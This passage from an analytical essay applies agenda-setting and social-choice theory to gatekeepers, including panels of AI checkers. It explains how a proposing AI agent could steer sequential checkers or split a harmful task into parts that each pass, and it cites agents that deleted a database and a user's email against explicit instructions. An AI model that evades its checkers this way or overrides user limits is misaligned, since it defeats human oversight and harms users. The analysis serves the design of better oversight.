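which means applying $\phi$ to the starting point $T$ times. Each application either moves to an option the proposer likes better or stays put. With $m$ options, there can be at most $m-1$ moves before the process stops at an unimprovable option. In a manipulable problem, that option has to be the proposer's favorite. If the problem isn't manipulable, there is at least one other unimprovable option, and a proposer that starts there can never leave it.

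The argument doesn't depend on majority rule. If a single gatekeeper ranks the options consistently, the process stops after one step, so the no-loss result also holds when that gatekeeper looks ahead.

Ali and colleagues mention Berry and Fowler's finding that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence over policy. This fits the theorem but supports it only weakly, because so many other theories would predict the same thing.

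### One option that stops the proposer

In Ali and colleagues' counterexample, the proposer still ranks the options w, x, y, z, but the majorities have changed. Now x beats both w and z, and w beats y. The only option the proposer prefers to x is w, which loses to x, so x is unimprovable.

Suppose the committee starts at z. In the last round the proposer could get either x or y passed, and it chooses x. In the round before, the members know that refusing leads to x, so they won't pass anything that leads to w. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the proposer gets x however many rounds there are.

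This proposer would be better off with a fixed list, w and then y. The committee would pass w, because refusing it would lead to y and a majority prefers w to y. A proposer free to adapt can't use that threat, because the members know that once they refuse w, the proposer would rather offer x than y. The proposer in the Coase example had the same problem when it wanted to hold out for 100.

### How common is manipulability?

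If the only issue is the size of one budget, the problem is manipulable only if the proposer and the median member want the same budget. Every budget between their two ideals is unimprovable, because any change the proposer would like moves the budget further from the median member's ideal.

With two issues, the condition fails whenever the proposer's ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the members' ideals. In the council example, Ruth's ideal for roads and parks is (0, 0), Sam's is (10, 0) and Tess's is (0, 10). Suppose policy starts at Ruth's ideal and the proposer wants (−8, −6). Ruth opposes any change, so a proposal needs both Sam and Tess, but any change that brings policy closer to both of them takes it further from the proposer's ideal. The proposer therefore can't move policy closer to its ideal, although two issues were enough to lead short-sighted members almost anywhere.

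A third issue changes this, even if the proposer already has what it wants on that issue. Suppose policy starts at (0, 0, 5), where the third number is library spending. The proposer wants library spending at 5, while all three members want 0. The proposer offers (−0.5, 0, 3.5), giving up a little on libraries to gain a little on roads.

| | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5.0 | 3.5 |
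| Sam | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Tess | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Proposer | 10.0 | 9.7 |

Everyone gains, so the old policy is no longer unimprovable. Ali and colleagues prove that the problem is almost always manipulable when there are three or more issues and members judge policies by their distance from their ideals. With exactly three issues, it is manipulable if no four of the ideals, including the proposer's, lie in the same plane. Given enough rounds, the proposer can then get as close as it likes to its ideal on every issue.

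The reason lies in small sideways moves, which barely change how far policy is from the proposer's ideal. With two issues, there are only two sideways directions, and the members may split between them. When policy is at Ruth's ideal, for example, Sam favors one direction, Tess favors the other and Ruth favors neither. With three issues, the sideways directions form a plane, and a majority will nearly always like at least one of them. The proposer then tilts that move slightly toward its own ideal, keeping the same majority.

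The proposer still gets its way even if the members' ideals are close together and its own is far away. With a fixed list, by contrast, McKelvey found that policy has to stay near the starting point when members largely agree. But the theorem guarantees the proposer's success only if there are enough rounds, and Ali and colleagues' bound on that number grows as the available improvements shrink. Members who nearly agree may leave the proposer only tiny improvements to offer, so a short process might still protect them.

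Ali and colleagues show that any choice becomes manipulable once the proposer can add transfers of money between the participants, provided that no member has a veto. In each round, the proposer can take away one member's benefits and use some of them to win over the others. If a proposal needs $q$ votes out of $n$, then $n/(n-q)$ rounds, rounded up, are enough. For a committee of nine, that is three rounds under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule, but nine rounds if eight members must agree. The proposer doesn't pay anyone in the final outcome.

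### Without a deadline

In all these results, everyone knows which round is last. The deadline helps the proposer because the proposer's final offer is take-it-or-leave-it. In the four-option example, the proposer can offer x in the last round, and the members can trust that x will be the final outcome. Without a deadline, x would always lead to w.

Suppose that bargaining in the example ends only when the proposer stops making proposals or fails to pass one. The committee would still go from x to w. But it would now stay at y, because members 2 and 3 prefer y to w and would refuse both x and w, since either would end in w. From z, the committee accepts y and stays there. The proposer therefore gets y from an open-ended process, rather than the w it gets with a known limit of three rounds.

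Diermeier and Fong studied this kind of process in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (2011), where a proposer can keep proposing changes to what the legislature has passed. In their example, three members divide $10 in whole dollars. The first member makes all the proposals and also votes, and indifferent members vote yes. The starting division is $3 for the proposer, $3 for the second member and $4 for the third.

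If the proposer can make only one offer, it takes the third member's money with the second member's consent and gets 7. If it can always reconsider, the second member refuses. Once the third member has nothing to lose, that member won't object to a division that gives the proposer everything, and the second member would then lose their money too. The second member therefore protects the third, and the proposer gets only 4.

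If the members know there will be at most two offers, the effect is the opposite. The third member will get nothing whether the first proposal passes or fails, so it doesn't object. The second offer then takes what the second member has left.

| Opportunities to propose | Proposer | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Two offers, with the limit known | 10 | 0 | 0 |
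| No fixed limit | 4 | 3 | 3 |

*Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) gives a real example of open-ended bargaining. The European Union's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80 percent of its decisions without a final vote, and discussion apparently ends when nobody can get a further change accepted.

Ali and colleagues draw on both papers to compare the two kinds of process for a finite set of options ranked without ties. A single proposer does at least as well with one offer as with no limit on offers, and at least as well with several offers as with one. In the open-ended process, it gets its favorite among a set of stable options, but only if a majority likes that option at least as much as the starting point. The outcome therefore passes the whole-outcome test, so foresight protects the committee in this case.

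This protection depends on members responding only to the current fallback and on nobody randomizing. Diermeier and Fong note that a proposer dividing money can eventually get all of it by randomizing its proposals, unless the legislature first votes on whether to take up the issue. In Anesi and Seidmann's more general model, which allows several proposers, a winning coalition can approve a change that leaves all its members worse off than at the start.

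A proposer facing far-sighted members may therefore gain by creating a deadline. Ali and colleagues suggest that the proposer could create a sense of crisis, or attach its proposal to something with a fixed date, such as raising the government's debt limit. The members needn't know the deadline from the beginning. When the proposer can make transfers under majority rule, three rounds' notice is enough.

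### The last proposer

Taking turns to propose may be a poor defense, because it can give the power to whoever goes last. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) studies legislators who each want a local project. Suppose there are five legislators, and each project is worth 10 to the one who wants it and costs all five about 3 each. At the start there are no projects.

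Whoever proposes last will include their own project and at most two others, which is enough for a majority, so at least two legislators will get nothing and still have to pay. In earlier rounds, the legislators who expect to be left out have a reason to join the last proposer in cutting other people's projects. If enough legislators have a turn to propose, or the last proposer also has an earlier turn, only the last proposer's project remains. That legislator gains about 7 and the other four lose about 3 each, compared with what they would have had if the group had never met.

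Bernheim and colleagues show that the last proposer can gain complete control in as few as three rounds. If nobody proposes twice in a row and everyone knows the order in advance, more than three quarters of the possible orders with three or more rounds give the last proposer this control from any starting point. This power may disappear if members learn who is proposing only when each round begins and the process can end without warning. They suggest that uncertainty about procedure might protect a group, but leave the idea for later work.

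The last proposer has much less power when one option beats all the others. If a majority of members have a chance to propose, that option wins, because any proposer who prefers it to the expected outcome can propose it.

*Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) finds that drawing proposers at random also works well when options lie along a line. Suppose the median member's ideal is 50. If a proposer moves policy to 70, the next proposer may come from the other side and could move it as far as 30. Proposing 50 removes that risk. Under some conditions on how members' ideals are spread, the median's ideal wins within a few rounds, often within two. This requires the proposers to look ahead but not the voters, because short-sighted and far-sighted voting lead to the same result.

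### When only some members look ahead

The proposer wins if all members are short-sighted or if all are far-sighted. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when some members look further ahead than others, but they suspect that it depends on the details, and their four-option example supports this. The table shows the outcome of that example with three rounds if the proposer and the far-sighted members know who is short-sighted.

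| Members who look ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | w |
| Only 1 | w |
| Only 2 | x |
| Only 3 | y |
| 1 and 2 | x |
| 1 and 3 | w |
| 2 and 3 | y |
| All three | w |

For instance, if only member 3 looks ahead, it refuses its favorite, y, in the first two rounds and accepts it in the third, when the proposer has no time left to replace it. This strategy fails when member 1 also looks ahead, because member 1 will then help the proposer avoid y.

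Ali and colleagues also make the strong assumption that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, including the proposer's. Private information wouldn't necessarily protect the members, though. Evdokimov studies voters who have private signals about what they want, in a process that ends when a proposal is first accepted. As the signals become very precise and everyone becomes very patient, the proposer can do as well as with full information, provided the signals are equally precise. If one voter's signal is far more precise, the result depends on how much the voters' preferences differ.

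When the options form a continuum, Ali and colleagues also have to assume that a member who is indifferent between the same two final outcomes always votes the same way. If members can break such ties differently each time, there is an equilibrium for dividing money in which the proposer has less power.

### A panel of AI checkers

Suppose several automated checkers decide on an AI agent's proposals by majority vote. Some of the model's assumptions fit this case well, since one agent makes all the proposals, it can adapt to each verdict, and each approved step changes the fallback. If the checkers judge by different criteria, a voting cycle can arise.

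The assumption that the checkers foresee everything fits much less well. To work backwards, they would have to know the agent's goals, and a panel usually exists because nobody is sure what the agent wants. Checkers that rule only on the action in front of them are closer to the short-sighted committee. Better foresight might help such a panel, but the table above shows that even perfect prediction by every checker might not.

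Checkers may also lack the fixed preferences that the theory assumes. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) finds that the wording of a prompt affects how far language models follow a default. A panel whose verdicts shift with the wording may be easier or harder to steer than the theorem implies, and its designers can't use the theorem to predict which.

An agent's session often has a limit on time or steps, which acts as a deadline if the agent and the checkers know it. Removing the limit would help far-sighted checkers in some cases, but with short-sighted checkers it would only give the agent more chances. An agent's approved actions take effect immediately, so a far-sighted checker would also have to weigh the harm done along the way, and could refuse a step because of that harm even if it would accept the end result.

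The biggest difference may be that designers can build a checker that sticks to a plan, as in the money pump, so it could keep the promise that member 3 couldn't. Ali and colleagues leave open how much members would gain by forming a bloc so that the proposer can't play them off against each other, and designers could build such a bloc into a panel. Choosing the rule is difficult, though. In the example, a designer would have to tell member 3 to refuse the option it likes best, and would need to know everyone's rankings to understand why it should.

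## When do parts that each pass add up to a whole that would fail?

In the last two sections, each accepted proposal replaced the one before it. But many plans, such as a budget, a building project or a piece of software, have parts that all stay in place, and a gatekeeper may have to rule on them one at a time. Whether it is safe to judge the parts separately depends on how they affect each other.

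Preferences or harms are *separable* if the value of one part doesn't depend on which other parts are present. The value of a plan is then the sum of the values of its parts. More generally, write $v_i$ for the value of part $i$ alone and $S$ for the set of parts in the plan. The plan's value is

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} v_i + I(S),$$

where $I(S)$ is the *interaction*, the difference that comes from having the parts together. If the parts are separable, it is zero for every combination. The two halves of a bridge have a large positive interaction, because each is nearly useless alone. Two medicines that are safe separately but dangerous together have a large negative one.

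### Harm from a combination

Suppose a gatekeeper refuses anything that would do more than 5 units of harm, and a plan has three parts, A, B and C. Each does 1 unit of harm alone, but all three together do 20.

| Parts present | Harm of the parts alone, added up | Interaction | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 17 | 20 |

A check of each part in isolation correctly passes all three, since each does only 1 unit of harm alone. A more capable checker would also pass them. A running total would catch small risks that accumulate, but here it reaches only 3, because most of the harm comes from the interaction between the parts. The gatekeeper could lower its limit below 1, but it would then refuse these parts in every plan, including the harmless ones.

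Checking the parts in pairs would also miss the problem, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and more than a million combinations in all.

The gatekeeper in the no-loss proof doesn't need to check every combination of parts, because it compares whole states. Having accepted A and B, it sees that adding C would raise the harm from 2 to 20, and refuses. This takes only one comparison per proposal, but the gatekeeper has to know what is already in place and how the new part would interact with it. Gatekeepers often lack that information. For example, different departments may approve different parts, or an automated checker may see only the current command.

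### Separation of duties

Accountants have a standard rule against letting one employee both create and approve payments. An employee with only one of these rights can't pay a fictitious supplier alone, but an employee with both can create the payment and then approve it. Each right is harmless without the other, so nearly all the danger comes from combining them.

The US Government Accountability Office describes segregation of duties as a rule ensuring that one individual does not control all critical stages of a process. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rulebook for federal managers, has a section on the rule.

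An organization can break this rule through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose a clerk gets the right to create payments in March, and in September asks for the right to approve them while a colleague is on leave. An administrator who asks only whether the clerk needs each right for the work will say yes both times. GAO reviewed audits of the Defense Department's service organizations for 2020 through 2024 and found that segregation of duties was one of the main areas where deficiencies contributed to auditors not giving a clean opinion.

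The rule works because accountants know in advance which rights are dangerous together, so the administrator can check a request against a short list. It protects less well against combinations nobody has thought of.

### A combination that nobody voted for

Suppose three voters decide on three propositions, and each votes no on a different one and yes on the other two. Each proposition passes two to one, so all three pass, even though no voter voted for all three.

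Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, study cases in which the winning combination gets the fewest votes of any. In an example with 13 voters and three offices, one combination of parties wins every office 7 to 6, but it is the only one of the eight possible combinations that no voter chose. Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, shows that every combination sufficiently close to the winning one can also have no votes.

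Brams and colleagues found a real case in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Nobody voted for the combination that won in the county, which is hardly surprising with 268 million possible combinations. Three of the propositions, all on environmental bonds, make a better example. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6 percent of voters chose, while 26 percent voted yes on all three and 25 percent no on all three. The US House of Representatives also passed both the budget and NAFTA in 1993, but only 18 percent of members voted for both.

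An outcome that nobody voted for may still pass the whole-outcome test. Suppose each of the three voters gains 1 from each proposition they support and loses 1 from the one they oppose. The package is then worth 1 to each voter, so all three would accept it. If each voter instead loses 3 from the proposition they oppose, the package is worth −1 to each of them. Each proposition would still pass two to one, but all three voters would reject the package.

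The parts don't interact in this example, because each voter's total is just the sum of the parts, so a single gatekeeper couldn't lose this way. The committee loses because, as in the four-option example, the outvoted member loses more from each vote than the two winners gain together.

### Cutting policies into slices

A proposer may be able to deliberately create parts that each pass but add up to a whole that would fail. Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, consider a proposer who can cut policies into slices and combine the slices into bills. For example, a space program could be split into missions to Mars, Jupiter and the Moon. In their main example, three voters decide by majority on education, gun control and taxes. Each voter gains 3 from one of the policies and loses 2 from each of the other two.

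Proposed one at a time, all three policies fail two to one. Proposed as a single bill, they fail unanimously, because every voter would lose 1. But the proposer can get everything through in three bills:

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of education, half of gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Half of education, half of taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
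| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bill passes two to one, and every voter ends up worse off than at the start.

Looking ahead doesn't help these voters. Because their preferences are separable, the value of a bill to them doesn't depend on what passes later, so they each vote for any bill that benefits them. Like member 3 in the four-option example, they could do better only by committing in advance to refuse something they like.

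Câmara and Eguia prove more generally that when a proposer can get something passed but not its whole platform, a group of voters large enough to block a bill ends up no better off than if nothing had passed. This holds under any voting rule short of unanimity. If most voters were gaining, the proposer could add more of what it wants until their gain was gone.

### When one vote depends on another

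Many voters' preferences on one proposal depend on which others pass. Suppose a town can afford two new buildings but not three. Three councillors are considering a pool, a library and a sports hall, and each has a different favorite pair. If they vote on all three buildings at once and each supports their favorite pair, every building passes two to one. The town must then pay for all three, which every councillor considers the worst outcome.

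Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when some voters have nonseparable preferences, majority votes on separate issues can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than every alternative. They can also produce a *Condorcet loser*, which would lose a majority vote against any other outcome. Lacy and Niou give a real example of such a paradox from a vote on the internet. Money is a likely cause of nonseparable preferences, since a voter who cares about the total cost may support a project only if others fail. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, show in a mathematical model that cost-consciousness makes preferences nonseparable.

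Voting on one issue at a time can help, because people see what has already passed. In the town, once the pool and the library have passed, all three councillors will reject the sports hall. Lacy and Niou find that voting in sequence, or letting voters trade votes, prevents Condorcet losers and outcomes that everyone likes less than every alternative. Both methods are easier in a legislature than in a referendum. But Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) show that when strategic voters decide issues in sequence, changing the order can't completely prevent such paradoxes.

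Voting in sequence also gives power to whoever sets the order. Whichever building comes last is the one the town doesn't get.

### The discursive dilemma

The parts of a decision can also be the reasons for it. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. By law, the defendant is liable only if a contract was valid and the defendant broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
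|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes on the conclusion directly. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars also call the doctrinal paradox.

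List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, asks when the order in which a group considers propositions can change its conclusions. In the model, the group considers one proposition at a time and follows its majority view unless that would contradict what it has already accepted, in which case it follows its earlier decisions.

List gives the example of a government with three members. They agree that they can afford two of three spending increases without raising taxes, but not all three.

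| | More for education | More for health | More for defense | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government decides on taxes first, it rules out an increase. It then approves more money for education and health, and has to turn down the defense increase that two of the three members want. If it decides on the three spending increases first, it approves all of them and has to raise taxes, which every member opposes. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the outcome on both defense and taxes without changing anyone's mind.

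List proves that the order can reverse the verdict on a proposition exactly when one consistent set of propositions that the group is initially inclined to accept implies the proposition, and another implies its opposite. In the government, majorities support the three spending increases, which together imply higher taxes, but a majority also opposes higher taxes.

No voting rule fully solves this problem. List shows that if a rule decides each proposition separately, treats the members equally and always gives an answer, then for some combinations of views the outcome will depend on the order. Requiring a large majority can prevent direct contradictions. With five propositions, requiring more than four fifths support for each is enough. Fewer than a fifth of members then reject any one accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that member's views are consistent.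 But many propositions will get no verdict. The problem also disappears if the members can be lined up from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side and its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition.

A single gatekeeper can have the same weakness if its first reactions are inconsistent. List imagines someone who is inclined to accept both that compulsory national service is unjustified because young people should be free to choose what they do after school, and that it is justified because it reduces crime. The argument this person considers first determines their conclusion. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use this model to explain why people choose differently when the same problem is framed differently. An automated checker with conflicting rules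 could be influenced in the same way if it gives priority to what it has already accepted.

### Bundling

A proposer can also combine parts that the gatekeeper would rather judge separately. Suppose one part is worth 5 to the gatekeeper and another is worth −4. The gatekeeper would accept only the first and gain 5 if it could judge them separately, but if it must take both or neither, it accepts both and gains 1. If the proposer can enlarge the unwanted part until it is worth −5, the gatekeeper gains nothing, as in the setter model.

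For a single gatekeeper that values whole packages correctly, splitting is more dangerous than bundling. Bundling can take away all the gain from the good part but, like any single offer, it can't leave the gatekeeper worse off than at the start. Splitting can leave the gatekeeper worse off by any amount if it judges each part in isolation, because it then misses the harm from interactions between the parts.

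In a committee, bundling can also block what most members want. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives an example with seven voters and nine issues. Each voter supports four issues and opposes five, so all seven reject the bundle. But seven of the nine issues would have passed separately, each with four votes.

A group that rejects a bundle can still approve all of its parts in separate votes. Jones and colleagues give an example in which three vegetarians, three meat eaters and one person who likes everything vote on pizza toppings. They reject a pizza with all the toppings six to one. The seller then offers the meat toppings and the vegetable toppings separately. Each set passes four to three, so the group gets the pizza it had rejected.

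### Why no fixed rule about splitting works

Always requiring a gatekeeper to judge parts separately would prevent unwanted extras, but it would also let through harmful combinations like A, B and C and block some good plans. Suppose each half of a bridge costs 3 and is worthless alone, while the whole bridge is worth 10. A gatekeeper judging each half separately would refuse both and miss a gain of 4. Jones and colleagues give a political version, in which a legislature votes for more police or teachers but refuses the taxes to pay for them.

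Requiring everything to go into one proposal would bring back the unwanted extras, but it would still prevent some of the losses from slicing. Câmara and Eguia prove that if all voters rank the policies in the same order, no voter is worse off when the proposer may offer only one bill. This doesn't hold in general. In their main example, the voters rank the policies differently, and the proposer's best single bill includes all of two policies and half of the third. If the bill contains education, gun control and half of the tax policy, voters 1 and 2 break even and voter 3 loses 2.5. With three bills, each voter lost 1, so the limit helps voters 1 and 2 but hurts voter 3.

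The outcome depends heavily on who divides the bundle. Jones and colleagues find that dividing it at random makes the group better off on average, and that more pieces help more, although in their simulations a random division into two completely reversed the result about 3 to 9 percent of the time. A hostile proposer can do much more damage. Using answers from a 2020 survey of American voters, Jones and colleagues built 1,000 committees of 31 people and looked for the worst way to divide 11 political issues into bundles. In every committee, some division gave the majority the result it opposed on most of the issues, usually seven or eight of the 11 and in one committee ten.

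These figures show what is possible rather than what is likely. Jones and colleagues assume that the proposer knows everyone's views, that each voter cares equally about every issue, and that voters have separable preferences, which they say is the case more often than not, even on related issues. They also left out the four issues with the most agreement.

### What a record of approvals shows

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that language model safeguards can be less reliable at stopping a harmful task when it is split into parts.

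A person who approves an AI agent's steps one by one may not have agreed to their combined result. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) argues that users give an agent a task and then approve individual operations, but the consequences come from the combined outcome. A record of forty-seven approvals could still fail to show whether the user wanted the result. In the formula above, each approval is evidence about the value of one part, but it may provide no evidence about the interaction.

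Approving an agent's steps one at a time differs from signing a long contract, even if the user saw every step and might have been able to work out the result. People who sign a contract have agreed to all of it, even if they considered the clauses separately, but the whole contract exists before they sign. An agent may not have chosen its later steps when the user approves the first. How much we can conclude from the record therefore depends on the information each request gave the user. If every request showed what was already in place and what the next step would add, the no-loss result suggests that the user would have accepted the whole as well, whereas forty-seven approvals of isolated commands are much weaker evidence of that.

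Huang's examples don't show this problem very clearly because the agents in them went against instructions. A coding agent deleted 1,206 records from a database although the user had set limits in capital letters, and another agent kept deleting a researcher's email after she had told it to stop. The harder case is one in which the user approved every step. Huang's point about the law applies to that case too. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but according to Huang it doesn't specify whether people must oversee the individual operations or the outcome.

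## What if only the proposer knows what a proposal will do?

A single gatekeeper that accepts only improvements can't end up worse off if it knows what each proposal would do, but gatekeepers often don't know. Voters haven't audited the school district, and a small checking program may be unable to determine what a more capable agent's code does.

Suppose a checker knows that nine in ten changes of a certain kind are worth 1 to it and the tenth is worth −5, but it can't tell them apart. The average change is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the checker accepts them all. That is sensible if the changes arrive at random, but the proposer chooses which ones to submit. If three in ten of its proposals are harmful, the average falls to 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, and the checker loses by accepting them, even though its estimate for changes in general was correct.

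A checker that allowed for the proposer's private knowledge would refuse everything, including the good changes. The proposer could tell the checker which changes are good, but how much the checker can believe depends on how far their interests differ.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it costs nothing and the receiver can't check it. An employer who asks applicants whether they are good workers learns nothing, because they all say yes. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture contrasts this case with a more surprising one from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), in which some talk stays credible even though interests conflict.

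Suppose a school district needs some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and only the board knows the figure. Voters want to spend exactly what the district needs, while the board wants to spend 5 more than that. The board makes a statement about the need, and then the voters set any budget they like.

If voters believed exact figures, a board that needed 40 would say 45. Voters would expect this and subtract 5, so the board would add more. An exact figure therefore can't be credible, but a vague one can. Sobel and Crawford show that, under standard assumptions, the informed side in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Here there can be three:

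| The board's message | True need | Budget the voters set |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 13 | 7 |
| "Middle" | 13 to 47 | 30 |
| "High" | 47 to 100 | 73 |

A board that needs 40 would like to have 45. If it says "middle" it gets 30, and if it says "high" it gets 73. Since 30 is closer to 45, the board does better by truthfully saying "middle".

To see how many ranges can fit, measure the need from 0 to 1 and write $b$ for the conflict of interest, the gap between the two sides' ideal budgets. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. Voters respond to a message with the midpoint of its range. On the boundary between two ranges the board must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal budget has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the lowest of $N$ ranges has length $\ell$, the lengths add up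 to

$$N\ell + 4b\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (N-1)) = N\ell + 2N(N-1)b = 1.$$

Since $\ell$ has to be positive, $N$ distinct messages are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

With $b = 1/20$, as in the example, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. With $b = 1/4$, it is exactly 1 for two messages, which is too high, so nothing the board says can inform the voters. Lecture slides from Columbia University state that any number of messages below the maximum is also possible. With a single message, the voters learn nothing.

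The voters' budget is right on average within each range, so on average the board gets none of the extra 5 it wants. But both sides lose precision. The three messages cut the voters' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from about 29 to about 13, whereas an honest report would have cut it to zero.

### Giving up the right to amend

If the voters let the board decide, they would overspend by 5 every time, a much smaller error than 13. So a gatekeeper can do better by obeying a slightly biased expert than by second-guessing one. The political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel developed a related argument in 1987 to explain why legislators sometimes agree not to amend a committee's bill. A committee that expects others to rewrite its bill has less reason to study the subject.

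In the school board example, suppose that nobody knows the need unless the board pays for a study, and that everyone can see whether it has done so. If voters give up the right to amend, they can only accept the board's budget or refuse it and close the schools, which is the outcome they like least. The table gives each side's average loss on the scale from 0 to 100, excluding the cost of the study.

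| | Voters' loss | Board's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can amend, no study | 833 | 858 |
| Voters can amend, study | 159 | 184 |
| No amendments, no study | 858 | 833 |
| No amendments, study | 25 | 0 |

The study saves the board 674 if voters can amend the board's budget and 833 if they can't. If the study costs the board the equivalent of 700, the board will pay for it only when the voters have given up the right to amend. The voters' loss then falls from 833 to 25.

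In the setter model, the same restriction took away all of the voters' possible gain. Here they get the board's knowledge in return, but they should still refuse the restriction if the conflict is large. If the board wanted 30 more than the district needed, the voters' loss would be 900, and they would do better to set a budget of 50 without knowing what the district needs.

An automated checker usually can't amend proposals, so it already has this disadvantage. The restriction may bring less benefit here than it does for the voters, because how carefully an AI agent studies a problem probably depends more on its training than on whether a particular checker might rewrite its work.

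### Seeing only the project put forward

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a gatekeeper that can verify what a proposed project would do but doesn't know which other projects the proposer could have offered. The gatekeeper decides in advance which kinds of project to allow, and the proposer picks its favorite among the allowed ones.

An earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), starts with company mergers. Suppose a regulator cares equally about gains to firms and gains to consumers, and a firm has two possible mergers.

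| | Gain to the firm | Gain to consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger A | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Merger B | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The firm proposes A if the regulator allows every merger with a positive total, and B if the regulator allows only mergers that don't hurt consumers. The total is higher with B, even though the stricter rule ignores half of what the regulator cares about. But the firm may have no merger except A, and then the regulator blocks something worth 6. With these numbers, the stricter rule is better on average if the firm also has B more than three quarters of the time.

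Armstrong and Vickers prove that whenever the proposer sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule forbids some that would benefit the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worth having, and doing so sometimes leads the proposer to offer a much better one. The gatekeeper should demand a larger benefit to itself from projects that the proposer gains more from, since the proposer passes over more alternatives to pick them.

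One of their examples has an exact solution. The gatekeeper cares only about its own payoff, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The proposer's payoff, $u$, can be anything from 0 to 1. All values are equally likely, and the number of available projects varies randomly around an average of $\mu$. The gatekeeper should then accept a project only if its own payoff is at least

$$r(u) = \frac{\mu u}{4 + \mu u}.$$

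| Proposer's payoff | Minimum for the gatekeeper, 2 projects on average | Minimum for the gatekeeper, 10 projects on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

A more capable proposer can presumably think of more ways to do a job. If so, its gatekeeper should be stricter, even if each proposal looks as good as a weaker proposer's would.

The rule works only if the gatekeeper sticks to it. When a proposer reports that it has nothing that qualifies, the gatekeeper will be tempted to accept an ordinary good project, and a proposer that expects this has a reason to hold back its better projects. Requiring the proposer to list all its options may not help either, because it can leave some out or, as Armstrong and Vickers note, add an artificial merger that is slightly worse for everyone. They also find that if the proposer has to search for projects at its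 own expense, the gatekeeper may do better to allow some that are bad for the gatekeeper, because this keeps the proposer searching.

### Formal and real authority

So far we have assumed that the gatekeeper can't learn what the proposer knows. Often it can, but the effort isn't worthwhile. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the options does better to approve the subordinate's choice than to risk picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority. For example, external members of a thesis jury who aren't involved until they receive the thesis usually have to accept it.

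In the model, both sides choose how much effort to put into learning about the possible projects. The gatekeeper succeeds with probability $E$ and the proposer with probability $e$. The gatekeeper's favorite project is worth $B$ to it, while the proposer's favorite is worth $\alpha B$ to the gatekeeper on average, so $\alpha$ measures how well their interests match. A gatekeeper that has learned about the projects picks its own favorite, and otherwise approves whatever an informed proposer recommends. Before the cost of its effort, its average payoff is

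$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

The gatekeeper therefore gains $B(1 - e\alpha)$ from being fully informed rather than never examining anything. Let $B$ be 100. If the proposer is informed 80 percent of the time and its favorite is worth 60 percent as much to the gatekeeper as the gatekeeper's own favorite, the gain is 52. If the proposer is always informed and its favorite is worth 95 percent as much, the gain is only 5. So the more competent and well-meaning a proposer seems, the less reason the gatekeeper has to examine its proposals. A gatekeeper will sensibly stop examining them when the effort outweighs the gain, and will then lose real authority while keeping its formal authority.

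Approving everything also has an advantage, because a subordinate who expects fewer reversals has more reason to look for good projects. Aghion and Tirole also describe less deliberate ways of losing control. A superior responsible for too many activities has little time to learn about each and endorses many poor projects, and an urgent decision leaves little time to investigate.

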